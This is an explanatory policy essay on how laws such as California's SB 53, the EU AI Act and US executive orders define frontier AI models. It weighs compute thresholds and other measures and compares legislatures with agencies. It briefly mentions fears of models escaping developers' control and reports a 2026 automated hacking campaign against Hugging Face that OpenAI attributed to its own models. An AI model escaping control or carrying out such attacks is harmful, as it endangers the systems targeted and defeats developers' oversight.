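# Who should define "frontier AI model" in law: legislatures, agencies and democratic legitimacy

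## What a legal definition of a frontier model does, and who can write one

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model among the most advanced of its time. Since 2023 governments have been writing rules for the companies that build such models, mostly because officials worry that the newest systems could help someone make a weapon or break into computer networks, or could escape their developers' control. California, New York and Illinois now have statutes, which *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank the American Enterprise Institute, compares. The European Union has its AI Act, and President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models in June 2026. The drafters of each had to decide which models and companies to cover.

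A law that regulates frontier models has to define them, because "frontier" has no settled technical meaning. Without a definition, a company has to guess whether the law applies to it, and may carry out duties it doesn't have or face a penalty for neglecting duties it does. The Institute for Law & AI's paper on US law, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, lists both errors among the harms of a missing definition, along with more litigation and weaker protection for the public.

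A definition also decides who bears the duties. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The bill's text, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It requires a "frontier developer" to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it. The tests of size, an amount of computation and an annual revenue, are in the definitions of these terms rather than in the sections that impose the duties. If the same incident involves a model just under the computation threshold, the developer has no duty to report it, although the legislature encourages a report.

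Anyone who can change the definition can therefore change which companies the law covers without changing its duties. While SB 53 was before the California Assembly, legislators raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, one of several changes that the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) attributed to the concerns of the bill's opponents. After that change, a frontier developer with annual revenue of $300 million would no longer face the heavier duties. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing the law, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's handling of AI risk for years.

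The right definition seems to depend on the policy it is used for. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to the experts advising California, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) endorsed the view that different AI policies merit different criteria for inclusion. A definition that covers a few too many companies does little harm if they only have to publish a short document, but it does a lot of harm if they have to get permission before release.

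### Foundation models and training compute

Most US definitions of "frontier model" start from the term "foundation model", which California defines as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This definition covers the model behind a general chatbot but excludes a program that can only play chess, however much computation its developers used to build it.

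That settles the kind of model but not how advanced it is. To judge how advanced a model is, lawmakers have relied mainly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, written as a power of ten. A compute threshold is the amount above which a law applies, or presumptively applies.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. People often confuse it with a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it can perform per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate the difference in *Training Compute Thresholds*. One Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training a few years ago, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs a total of about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

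For a language model there is a short way to estimate the total. During training the computer processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Each token costs roughly two operations per parameter on the way forward through the model, a multiplication and an addition, and roughly four more on the way back, when the computer works out how to adjust each parameter. Hence:

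training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked case, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 operations

That is a small model. The threshold of 10^26 operations, which President Biden used in 2023 and California kept, is about 1,300 times higher. A developer would just cross it by training a model of one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. (The formula assumes that every parameter takes part in processing every token. In many recent models only a fraction do, and then only that fraction counts.)

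A model's total training computation also depends on what is counted. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. California's legislature also included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of improving a model after that run. The European Commission adds the computation used to generate artificial training data that the developer keeps private, and it accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. One model can therefore have different totals under different laws, which matters mainly for models near a legal threshold.

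Compute thresholds are useful mainly because a developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Heim and Koessler defend the thresholds on these grounds, but only as an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look. They regard compute as a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause, and they would not use it to decide which precautions a developer must take.

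### The legal forms a definition can take

A compute threshold, or any other test, can go into several kinds of legal document. The choice of document determines who may change the test later and how quickly, and whether companies must follow it.

The most durable form is a statutory definition, which is written into an act passed by a legislature. In Congress and in nearly every state, a member introduces a bill, committees examine and amend it, and both chambers must pass the same text. The president or governor then signs or vetoes it, and once it is law only another act can change it. SB 53 took a little under nine months, by the dates on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It was introduced on 7 January 2025, passed the Senate on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September, and became law on 29 September.

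An agency usually writes a regulatory definition, using power that a statute delegates to it. Under the federal procedure, called notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposed rule and takes public comments. It then answers the comments, publishes a final text and normally waits at least 30 to 60 days before the rule binds anyone. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that reaching a final rule takes from several months to several years.

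A president can skip both routes by signing an executive order, which needs no vote and no comment period. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined "dual-use foundation model" and attached reporting duties to it. The weakness of an executive order is that a later president can revoke it, as President Trump did with this one in January 2025. The current order, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide at what point it becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing.

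This is a quick way to define a category by what models can do, and the director can presumably change the definition whenever test results warrant it. But the public cannot read the definition. An official has described the framework for developers as final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had still not released it in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, so whether it is "voluntary" is also in dispute.

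Guidance is formally weaker still, because it explains how an agency reads a law without binding anyone. The EU's AI Act defines "general-purpose AI model" with phrases like "significant generality" and gives no number. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines under which it will generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is the Act's broad category, and the Act has a separate, much higher threshold for the most advanced models. The 10^23 figure is only an indication. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose.

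Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges. But the Commission also enforces the Act and has announced that it will follow its own reading when it does, so ignoring the guidelines would be risky for a company. The Commission published them less than three months after opening the public consultation. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in a collection of AI definitions for the policy organisation Aspen Digital, see the appeal of using guidance. The Commission can revise it far more easily than legislators can amend the Act, although this leaves companies with less certainty. Even so, they expect the guidance to trail slightly behind the leading models.

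Last, a legislature can keep the decision and ask an agency for advice, as California did. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must tell the legislature whether it recommends changing what counts as a frontier model, a frontier developer or a large frontier developer, and what the changes should be. The Governor of California (2025) presented these recommendations as the law's provision for responsiveness, but legislators must still pass a bill to change the definitions. An earlier draft would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the removal of that power among the concessions to opponents.

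### The basic trade

Of these forms, statutes and agency rules are the main ones that bind private companies, and each has advantages the other lacks. According to the Institute for Law & AI, passing a law takes more effort than making a rule and gives opponents more chances to stop it, so agencies can issue more rules, in finer detail, and update them more easily. Agencies can also build up expertise in a narrow field, which is hard for a congressional office that has to cover many unrelated subjects. The institute says that statutes, however, have more democratic legitimacy and are more legally resilient, because some challenges that might persuade a court to strike down a rule can't be brought against a statute.

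This trade-off is between technical soundness and democratic legitimacy. Technical soundness is how well a definition picks out the models the law is meant to cover, now and as the technology changes, and how reliably people can apply it. Democratic legitimacy is how far those bound by the definition, and the public it protects, have reason to accept it as made by people who answer to them.

The trade-off between speed and accountability is less strict than it sounds. California's legislators finished SB 53 in less time than many federal rules take, and notice and comment gives the public a say in agency rules, which the Institute counts as a gain in accountability. The agency's advantage is probably clearest the second and third time a definition needs changing. A legislature must repeat the whole process, in competition with every other bill of the session, whereas an agency with a standing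 power only has to reopen its own rule.

A legislature can also write a broad definition and authorise an agency to fill in and update the details, which the Institute thinks can give Congress the best of both approaches. Biden's order worked this way, although it was not a statute. It described dangerous abilities in general terms and instructed the Department of Commerce to set precise technical conditions and keep them current. A compute threshold applied until the department did so. An agency's definition can clarify a statutory one but generally cannot override it. If legislators let an agency adjust only the number of operations, the agency cannot switch to another measure when operations turn out to be a poor one.

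### Two invented models

Suppose there are two models, A and B. Both are inventions, though neither is far-fetched.

Model A comes from a small company. It matches the best public models at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and its training took 5 × 10^24 operations, about what the formula gives for 70 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens. The cost follows from the speed of the chips. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the figure in the European Commission's guidelines. Assume that the company gets 40% of that in practice and rents each chip for $2 an hour:

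989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour

5 × 10^24 ÷ (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 3.5 million chip-hours

3.5 million × $2 ≈ $7 million

Two thousand such chips would finish the training run in about ten weeks. The $7 million covers only the computer time, not salaries, data or failed experiments, but many companies could raise that much.

Model B took 2 × 10^26 operations, forty times as many, which would cost about $280 million at the same speed and price. It was impressive when it came out but is now far behind the frontier, and anyone who wanted help with an attack would choose something newer.

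A definition is under-inclusive if it misses models that pose the risk the law targets, and over-inclusive if it covers models that do not. If a law targets dangerous hacking ability, leaving out Model A would make its definition under-inclusive, and keeping Model B under full duties would make it over-inclusive. Heim and Koessler accept that any compute threshold risks both errors, since some models trained with little compute could be dangerous and some trained with a great deal may be fairly harmless. California's legislators anticipated at least the risk of under-inclusion, writing into SB 53 a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

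## Technical soundness: which measures keep track of the frontier

A threshold of 10^26 operations would leave out Model A, which has the dangerous hacking ability but took less compute to train, and cover Model B, which took more compute but has fallen behind. Every other measure also misclassifies some models. Three tests help to compare them: whether the measure tracks the risk the law is about, whether someone can work it out before the duty has to apply, and whether a line drawn today will still fall in the right place a few years later.

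How early a developer needs to know whether the law applies depends on the duty. A developer who must protect a model from theft during training needs to know before training starts. If the only duty is to publish a report at release, a test result that arrives a week before release is early enough.

### Six measures

Lawmakers have used or could use at least six measures, and they do roughly as follows:

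| Measure | Tracks the risk? | Known in time? | Stays accurate? | Statute or experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | Yes, before training | No, better methods erode it | A statute can fix the number, but someone must keep revising it |
| Training cost | Roughly, through compute | Mostly, from the budget | No, a dollar buys more each year | A statute can fix it, with accounting rules |
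| Capability | Well, if the tests are good | Only once there is a model to test | Yes, until models outgrow the tests | Experts, continually |
| Risk | Directly | Rarely | Only with regular reassessment | Experts, continually |
| Novelty | Only for unfamiliar dangers | Partly | Yes, because it moves with the frontier | A statute can fix a formula, but judging what people understand takes experts |
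| Developer size or spending | Weakly | Yes, from the accounts | While the frontier stays expensive | A statute can fix it |

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds by linking compute to risk in three steps, each of which is a correlation with exceptions. First, a model trained with more compute usually has a lower loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers have measured this relation closely enough to describe it with "scaling laws". Second, a model with a lower loss tends to be more capable. Third, a more capable model tends to pose greater risks, because its misuse can do more damage and more people come to rely on it.

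Training cost follows compute fairly closely, and a developer knows its budget in advance, but a fixed cost threshold would allow more compute as chips improve. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) draws on a projection in which chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If the price of a chip stayed the same, a fixed budget would buy about 4.5 times as many operations after three years. A threshold of $100 million would therefore exempt increasingly large training runs, and developers could gain further from better methods. A legislature that mainly wants to spare small companies might accept that. The total also depends on which expenses count. A company that owns its chips, or that abandons nine experimental runs for each one it keeps, could in good faith report very different totals depending on how it counts those expenses.

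Capability, meaning what a model can do on tests of skills such as hacking or biological knowledge, is much closer to what worries officials. A statute can describe dangerous abilities in words, as Biden's order did, but somebody has to choose the tests and the pass marks, and replace the tests once every new model passes them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Results also depend on the testing method, since the same model will do better with an hour and a set of software tools than with a few seconds and no tools. And a capability test can't help a developer decide how closely to guard a training run that starts next month.

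Risk also depends on everything outside the model, including who can get access to it, how many of them intend harm, and how well hospitals and power companies can defend themselves, so it can change even when the model doesn't. The risk from Model A is modest if its developer offers it only to vetted security firms and much larger if the developer posts the parameters online, although the compute, cost and test scores are the same. Heim and Koessler regard risk estimates as a better guide than compute but much harder to produce. A legislature could not write the result of a risk assessment into an act years ahead, so it could only specify who makes the assessment and what standard they apply.

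A novelty test would cover models whose abilities nobody yet understands and stop covering them once people had enough experience with them. That suits duties to test and report, which exist to find out what a model can do. The test would have covered Model B at its release and dropped it later, which seems right. But it would miss Model A, which is dangerous for familiar reasons and has the same abilities as models people already know well. A legislature could write a mechanical version of the test into a statute, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. But developers rarely publish their training compute, so an official would have to estimate the largest run, and an estimate three times too high would triple the threshold.

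A developer's size or spending is a poor guide to how dangerous any one model is, but it better indicates whether the developer can afford lawyers and a safety team. A California Assembly committee added the revenue test to SB 53 for that second purpose, to avoid over-burdening start-ups.

### Where 10^26 came from

President Biden's order of October 2023 did not explain its threshold of 10^26 operations, but a possible reason can be inferred from the models of the time. Kumar and Manning put the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. By such estimates, no existing model had reached the threshold, and the next generation was likely to cross it. This fits the order's main requirement, which was to tell the government about training runs under way or planned. A threshold just above the existing models gave officials notice of the next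 ones without covering products already on sale.

Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was probably the first model to cross the order's threshold, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. President Trump had already revoked the order by then.

So 10^26 seems to have been the limit of what developers had done, and nobody had found that models become dangerous there. Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Within weeks of the order, EU negotiators settled the AI Act and chose 10^25 as the point at which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Heim and Koessler consider it highly uncertain how much risk goes with any given amount of compute, which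 may be why two governments with much the same evidence chose thresholds that differed by a factor of ten.

California kept the threshold in 2025, when at least one existing model had already reached it. A threshold set at the limit of existing models in 2023 needs a different justification three years later, and it can both include models that are no longer at the frontier and miss models that are.

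### More models above the line

The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. If that continues, dozens of models will soon exceed a fixed threshold that only one exceeds today.

Kumar and Manning estimated how many models would exceed a given training compute threshold. They assumed that the world's total AI compute grows by a median of 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with weights they admit are subjective. They also assumed that developers would spend 40% of the total on training models for public release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that, with the rest going to experiments and to running finished models. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the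 largest.

In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26. Kumar and Manning expect 165 above the lower threshold by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above the higher one (45 to 148), with more new models crossing each year than the year before. If the law instead used a relative threshold and covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

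Epoch AI projected investment in the largest run, the price and performance of chips, the length of training and the number of models released, and got similar results. Its median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast for 2030 falls to 61 in its conservative scenario, where investment levels off, and rises to 528 in its aggressive one. These counts treat a base model and its later refinements as a single model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more.

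The agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because both draw on Epoch AI's database. The database leaves out obscure models, so the counts are too low for thresholds far below the frontier. But Kumar and Manning point out that some of the models will never be on sale in the EU or the United States, so any one regulator could have fewer to deal with.

A growing count of covered models also does not necessarily mean that the law covers too many. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 will probably be at least as capable as one trained with 10^26 in 2025. If the earlier model deserved scrutiny because of what it could do, so does the later one, unless people have since learned that such models are harmless or have strengthened their defences. Heim and Koessler list both as reasons to raise a threshold. They add that as computing gets cheaper, poorer companies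 cross the threshold and the rules burden them more heavily. US export controls on supercomputers had a similar problem, as ordinary machines kept exceeding the speed limits.

### The same ability from fewer operations

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put this gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, three years divide the necessary compute by 6 × 6 × 6, or 216:

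10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 5 × 10^23 operations

At the chip speed and rental price used to estimate Model A's cost at $7 million, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and one of 5 × 10^23 costs about $700,000. After only about 20 months, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with 5 × 10^24 operations, the amount used to train Model A.

The result depends heavily on the rate. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the figure after three years would be about 4 × 10^24, and at tenfold it would be 10^23. Sixfold is also an average, and some improvements may help very large runs more than small ones. But even at threefold a year, the right threshold would fall by a factor of 27 in three years, far more than the 30% margin of error that the European Commission accepts in a developer's own count.

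A single compute threshold can't hold both the level of danger and the number of regulated models steady over time. If a legislature had set its threshold at 10^26 in 2023 and then lowered it to keep covering models of the same ability, the threshold would now be somewhere near 5 × 10^23. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 in May 2025, so the law would cover many models, including many from companies that nobody had in mind in 2023. If the legislature instead raised the threshold to keep the number of covered models manageable, it would exempt models more capable than the ones that prompted the law.

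### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This put them below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion that cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, many of the models took considerably fewer operations, and the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the main training run.

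This is the first direct evidence from a leading developer. How a law uses the number matters a good deal, because a law that covers models one by one would miss most of the year's Claude models, including some of the best in the world when they came out. SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents has this gap, so it would not cover an accident with one of those models.

A law that covers developers does better, as long as one large training run is enough to bring in the whole company. Kaplan wrote "most", which leaves room for a few models above the line. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are probably above it. One such model would make Anthropic a covered developer, and a legislature could then attach duties to everything the company builds, but it would have to do so expressly. If the law identifies the developer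 by its largest model but imposes each duty only on models above 10^26, the company's models below that threshold are still exempt.

Neither kind of law would cover a company that never crosses the threshold. Such a company used to seem well behind the frontier, but its models might now be very good.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Legislators had relied on such estimates because developers seldom publish the real figures. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations and now thinks some of them took less than 10^26. Forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 operations also rely on outside estimates. If those are generally too high, over-inclusion is arriving later than forecast and under-inclusion sooner.

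The same uncertainty affects the debate over where to move the threshold. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations would impose costs on smaller developers. He said it was about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later it emerged that most of the year's Claude models were less than ten times above the proposed threshold, if they exceeded it at all. Sacks's concern about cost still has some merit, because a run of 10^25 operations costs around $14 million at the price used above, which a well-funded start-up can pay.

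### What a count of operations leaves out

Lowering the compute threshold on a schedule could account for sixfold gains, but developers have also changed how they build models, and the compute count now leaves out some of what makes a model capable. Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy staff made this case in a joint newsletter article. They write that when the EU drafted its AI Act, the main training run accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, and more compute fairly reliably meant a better model.

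Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the internal outputs of a large "teacher". The student gets much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and needed about 3% of the compute. Most rules count only the compute used to train the student. A law that regulates developers may still cover a company that trained both models, because of the teacher, but a company that distills someone else's model may never come near the threshold.

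Developers also use models to write training data for other models. Generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much computation as the main training run. Biden's order, unlike the EU's rules, did not count such computation.

Reinforcement learning is the larger problem. A developer gives a trained model many tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour leads to good results, which has proved very effective at teaching models to reason through hard problems. This training raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth of the compute of its main training run. An operation used this way can add far more ability than one used for training on more text, but both count equally towards a legal threshold.

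In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised counting only the main training run, partly because the later stage usually took about 1% as much compute. That advice is now badly outdated. By the time of the joint article, the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and, according to the article, could soon make up most of the total. California's decision to count reinforcement learning looks sounder, although adding up different kinds of operations still gives a poor measure of ability.

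Anthropic's figures count against replacing compute with loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed as one basis for shared limits on AI development. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss at the end of their main training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The comparison is loose, because the two companies measure loss on different texts and the tests used different settings. Kaplan also objects that developers under a limit on loss might simply do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

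Finally, a developer or user can use more compute after training by letting the model work longer on each question. OpenAI's o1, with extra reasoning training and long thinking time, scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions where GPT-4o scored 48%. The joint article's guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o and needed less than 10% more compute. Tools such as a web browser or a place to run code raise performance further. Compute used to answer questions does not count towards a training threshold, and the amount can change every day after release. A regulator who classified a model at release would have to consider what it could do a year later with ten times the compute per question.

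### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler foresaw part of this, and they defend compute only as a first filter. They want a threshold to let regulators identify which developers are building potentially dangerous models, and to make those developers investigate how dangerous the models are. Capability tests would then determine which precautions to require. If a law demands precautions from the start, they would let a developer drop them once tests show that they are unnecessary. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all.

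On this view, over-inclusion is a small problem. Model B crosses the threshold, its developer runs some tests, the results are unremarkable, and the heavier duties fall away. They also argue that the threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it generally ends up with a weaker and therefore less risky model.

Under-inclusion is the more serious flaw in a filter, because the second stage can release a model that was wrongly included but can't examine one that was left out. The threshold excludes Model A, for example, so it is never tested. The argument about dodging has also weakened, because distillation and reinforcement learning now let a developer cut compute and keep much of the ability. Heim and Koessler answer that efficiency gains erode a threshold gradually, which gives regulators time to revise it and add other measures, and that other laws can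 deal with some dangerous small models. The joint article concedes that revising the number would be enough if only efficiency in the main training run were changing, but questions whether it is enough when the whole training process changes, since nobody yet knows how much ability each kind of computation adds.

However, they do not recommend abandoning compute, and they expect the most advanced abilities to keep appearing among the models with the largest training budgets. Despite the disclosure about 10^26, Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. At any one time, the models trained with the most compute tend to be the best, but the amount required keeps changing. The evidence is therefore a much stronger argument against a fixed number than against using compute to decide where to look first. A sensible first filter would probably combine a low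 threshold with light duties, and give someone the power to revise the threshold more often than once every few years.

### Covering companies instead of models

A legislature could also cover the companies that build AI models instead of trying to rank the models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in June 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage on a feature of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development. They argue that this trigger is less likely to go out of date because it does not depend on current training methods. They also point to company practices as a source of danger. How well a company guards its models, what it does with them before release and whether it listens to its own safety staff affect every model it builds.

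Suppose a company trains ten models in a year with 8 × 10^25 operations each. At the prices used above, the computing would cost about $1.1 billion. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations per model would cover none of them, while a law that covers any company spending more than $1 billion a year would cover all ten. Under the second law, nobody has to decide whether two versions count as one model, or how many operations the company spent on synthetic data.

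In July 2026, a hacking campaign carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, KQED reported. OpenAI said that a combination of its own models was behind the campaign, including a more capable model it had not yet released. A legal duty that begins at release comes too late to prevent harm from an unreleased model. California officials have since moved towards rules on how companies work. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement from the Governor of California, recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, a research practice that might not correspond to any single model.

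A spending test can cover too many companies, since a bank or a retailer might spend a billion dollars on AI without training anything like a frontier model. Adding a low compute threshold would exclude most such companies, but it would bring back some of the work of counting compute. Companies can also divide spending among affiliates or argue over what counts as research, so the statute would need rules about corporate groups. Revenue is easier to verify than research spending but is a worse test, because a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything.

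Model A is the most serious difficulty for company-based rules, because its developer would fall far below any spending threshold meant for the largest laboratories. Supporters of these rules can reply that the largest laboratories usually reach a dangerous ability first, so regulating them gives everyone else some warning. That is a fair reply if the warning is long enough to be useful, but at sixfold efficiency gains a year it would last only about 20 months, and less if the small company can distil a larger model. A law triggered by spending would therefore need a separate provision for such companies. Of the six measures, only capability and risk would identify Model A as dangerous, and both need experts who keep testing.

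## Democratic legitimacy: the arguments for legislatures and for agencies

If it takes experts to recognise a dangerous model, an agency that employs them seems the natural choice to write the definition. But the definition also determines which companies have legal duties and which dangers the public must live with, and the experts are unelected. How much that matters depends on what makes a rule legitimate.

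Scholars of the European Union distinguish three sources of legitimacy. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf described the first two in 1999. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' part in making a rule, directly or through the people they elect. Output legitimacy comes from how well the rule solves the public's problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether officials work efficiently and openly, consult those affected and answer for the result. Borrowing from Lincoln, she describes input as government by and of the people and output as government for the people, and adds throughput as government with the people. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019) uses plainer names for input, throughput and output, calling them political, procedural and performance legitimacy.

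A definition of "frontier model" has input legitimacy if people who answer to voters chose whom it covers and voters can get it changed by electing someone else. It has throughput legitimacy if outsiders can read it, find out why the drafters chose it, object before it takes effect and get a reply. It has output legitimacy if it covers the models people want watched and doesn't burden other companies needlessly.

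Output legitimacy overlaps with technical soundness, but Schmidt also expects a policy to fit citizens' values. A definition could perfectly identify the models that are dangerous by its own standard and still fail to meet this expectation if most people reject that standard.

President Trump's June 2026 order shows how much input, output and throughput legitimacy can differ within one definition. An elected president signed it, so it has some input legitimacy. Its output may be excellent, since the National Security Agency tests what models can do. But the definition is secret, so the public can't judge the output, and the order has almost no throughput legitimacy. SB 53 is nearly the reverse. Elected legislators passed it and its text is public, but its threshold is already becoming a less reliable way to identify the best models.

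Schmidt argues that raising one kind of legitimacy need not lower the others. They can also fall together. A definition that no longer covers the models it was written for loses some of its claim to public acceptance, even if many legislators voted for it.

### The case for legislatures

The argument for putting the definition in a statute has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The scope of a law settles who bears its burdens and which risks everyone else must tolerate.
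2. Those are value judgments.
3. Value judgments that bind the public belong to elected representatives.
4. So the scope of the law belongs in a statute.

McCubbins, a political scientist, traces the claim about elected representatives to social contract theory, which holds that a government may coerce people only with their consent, and that they give this consent through an elected legislature. Thomas Jefferson's followers concluded that Congress should write specific statutes, because officials with wide latitude to interpret the law would in effect be making it.

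The law professor David Schoenbrod (1999) argues in *Delegation and Democracy* that legislators who vote for a duty must take responsibility for both its benefits and its costs, because the Constitution requires majorities in both houses and a recorded vote whenever a fifth of the members present want one. If they instead vote for a popular goal and leave the duties to an agency, they can take credit for the goal and blame the agency for the costs. They can also then help constituents on both sides of a dispute with the agency, since nobody publishes a record of that help. Congressional testimony that calls delegation a "political shell game", available on the Cato Institute's website, draws on Schoenbrod's work.

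Schoenbrod's main example is the Clean Air Act of 1970. Nearly every legislator could vote for clean air, and the act passed almost unanimously. One of the few provisions they fought over required new cars to emit 90% less of three pollutants, which Schoenbrod regards as the one true law in the statute. If a bill limits a factory to X pounds of sulphur, a legislator can propose Y pounds instead, and everyone then has to take a side in public. He also blames delegation for years of delay in dealing with leaded petrol, which Congress had left to an agency that was slow to act.

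A compute threshold in a bill gives people a specific number to argue about. A bill that told an agency to regulate "models posing catastrophic risk" would attract few opponents, but a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations drew an objection almost at once. In October 2026 David Sacks posted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

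Schoenbrod also cites a fast procedure for repealing agency rules that Congress created in the 1990s. In the procedure's first eighteen months, agencies issued thousands of rules, but the Senate voted on only one of them and the House on none. He took this as proof that legislators avoid responsibility. This evidence is now dated, because Congress has since used the procedure much more, though mainly in the months after a new president takes office.

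### Is 10^26 a value judgment?

The scope of the definition fairly clearly determines who bears the burden. Kumar and Manning forecast that lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would roughly double the number of models covered at the end of 2028. Arnold and Bernardo note that arguments about a threshold often concern its effect on one class of company. But legislators can deal with that class directly, without changing the threshold, by exempting small businesses, giving them lighter duties, or releasing a developer from its duties after its model has gone months without causing harm.

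Whether the number itself is a value judgment is harder to say. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials cover a model whenever

chance of a disaster × damage × share of the risk that the duties remove > cost of the duties

Say the duties cost $2 million per model and remove a fifth of the risk, and a disaster would do $10 billion of damage. Officials should then cover a model if its chance of causing a disaster is above

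$2 million ÷ (0.2 × $10 billion) = 1 in 1,000

Suppose experts agree that the chance of disaster is 1 in 500 for a model trained with 10^26 operations and 1 in 5,000 for one trained with 10^25. The threshold should then be 10^26. Suppose someone else accepts these estimates but puts a higher value on the lives lost, and so counts the same disaster as $100 billion. The break-even chance falls to 1 in 10,000, and the threshold should be 10^25. The two people disagree about the threshold only because they value the lives lost differently, which is not a question AI experts can settle.

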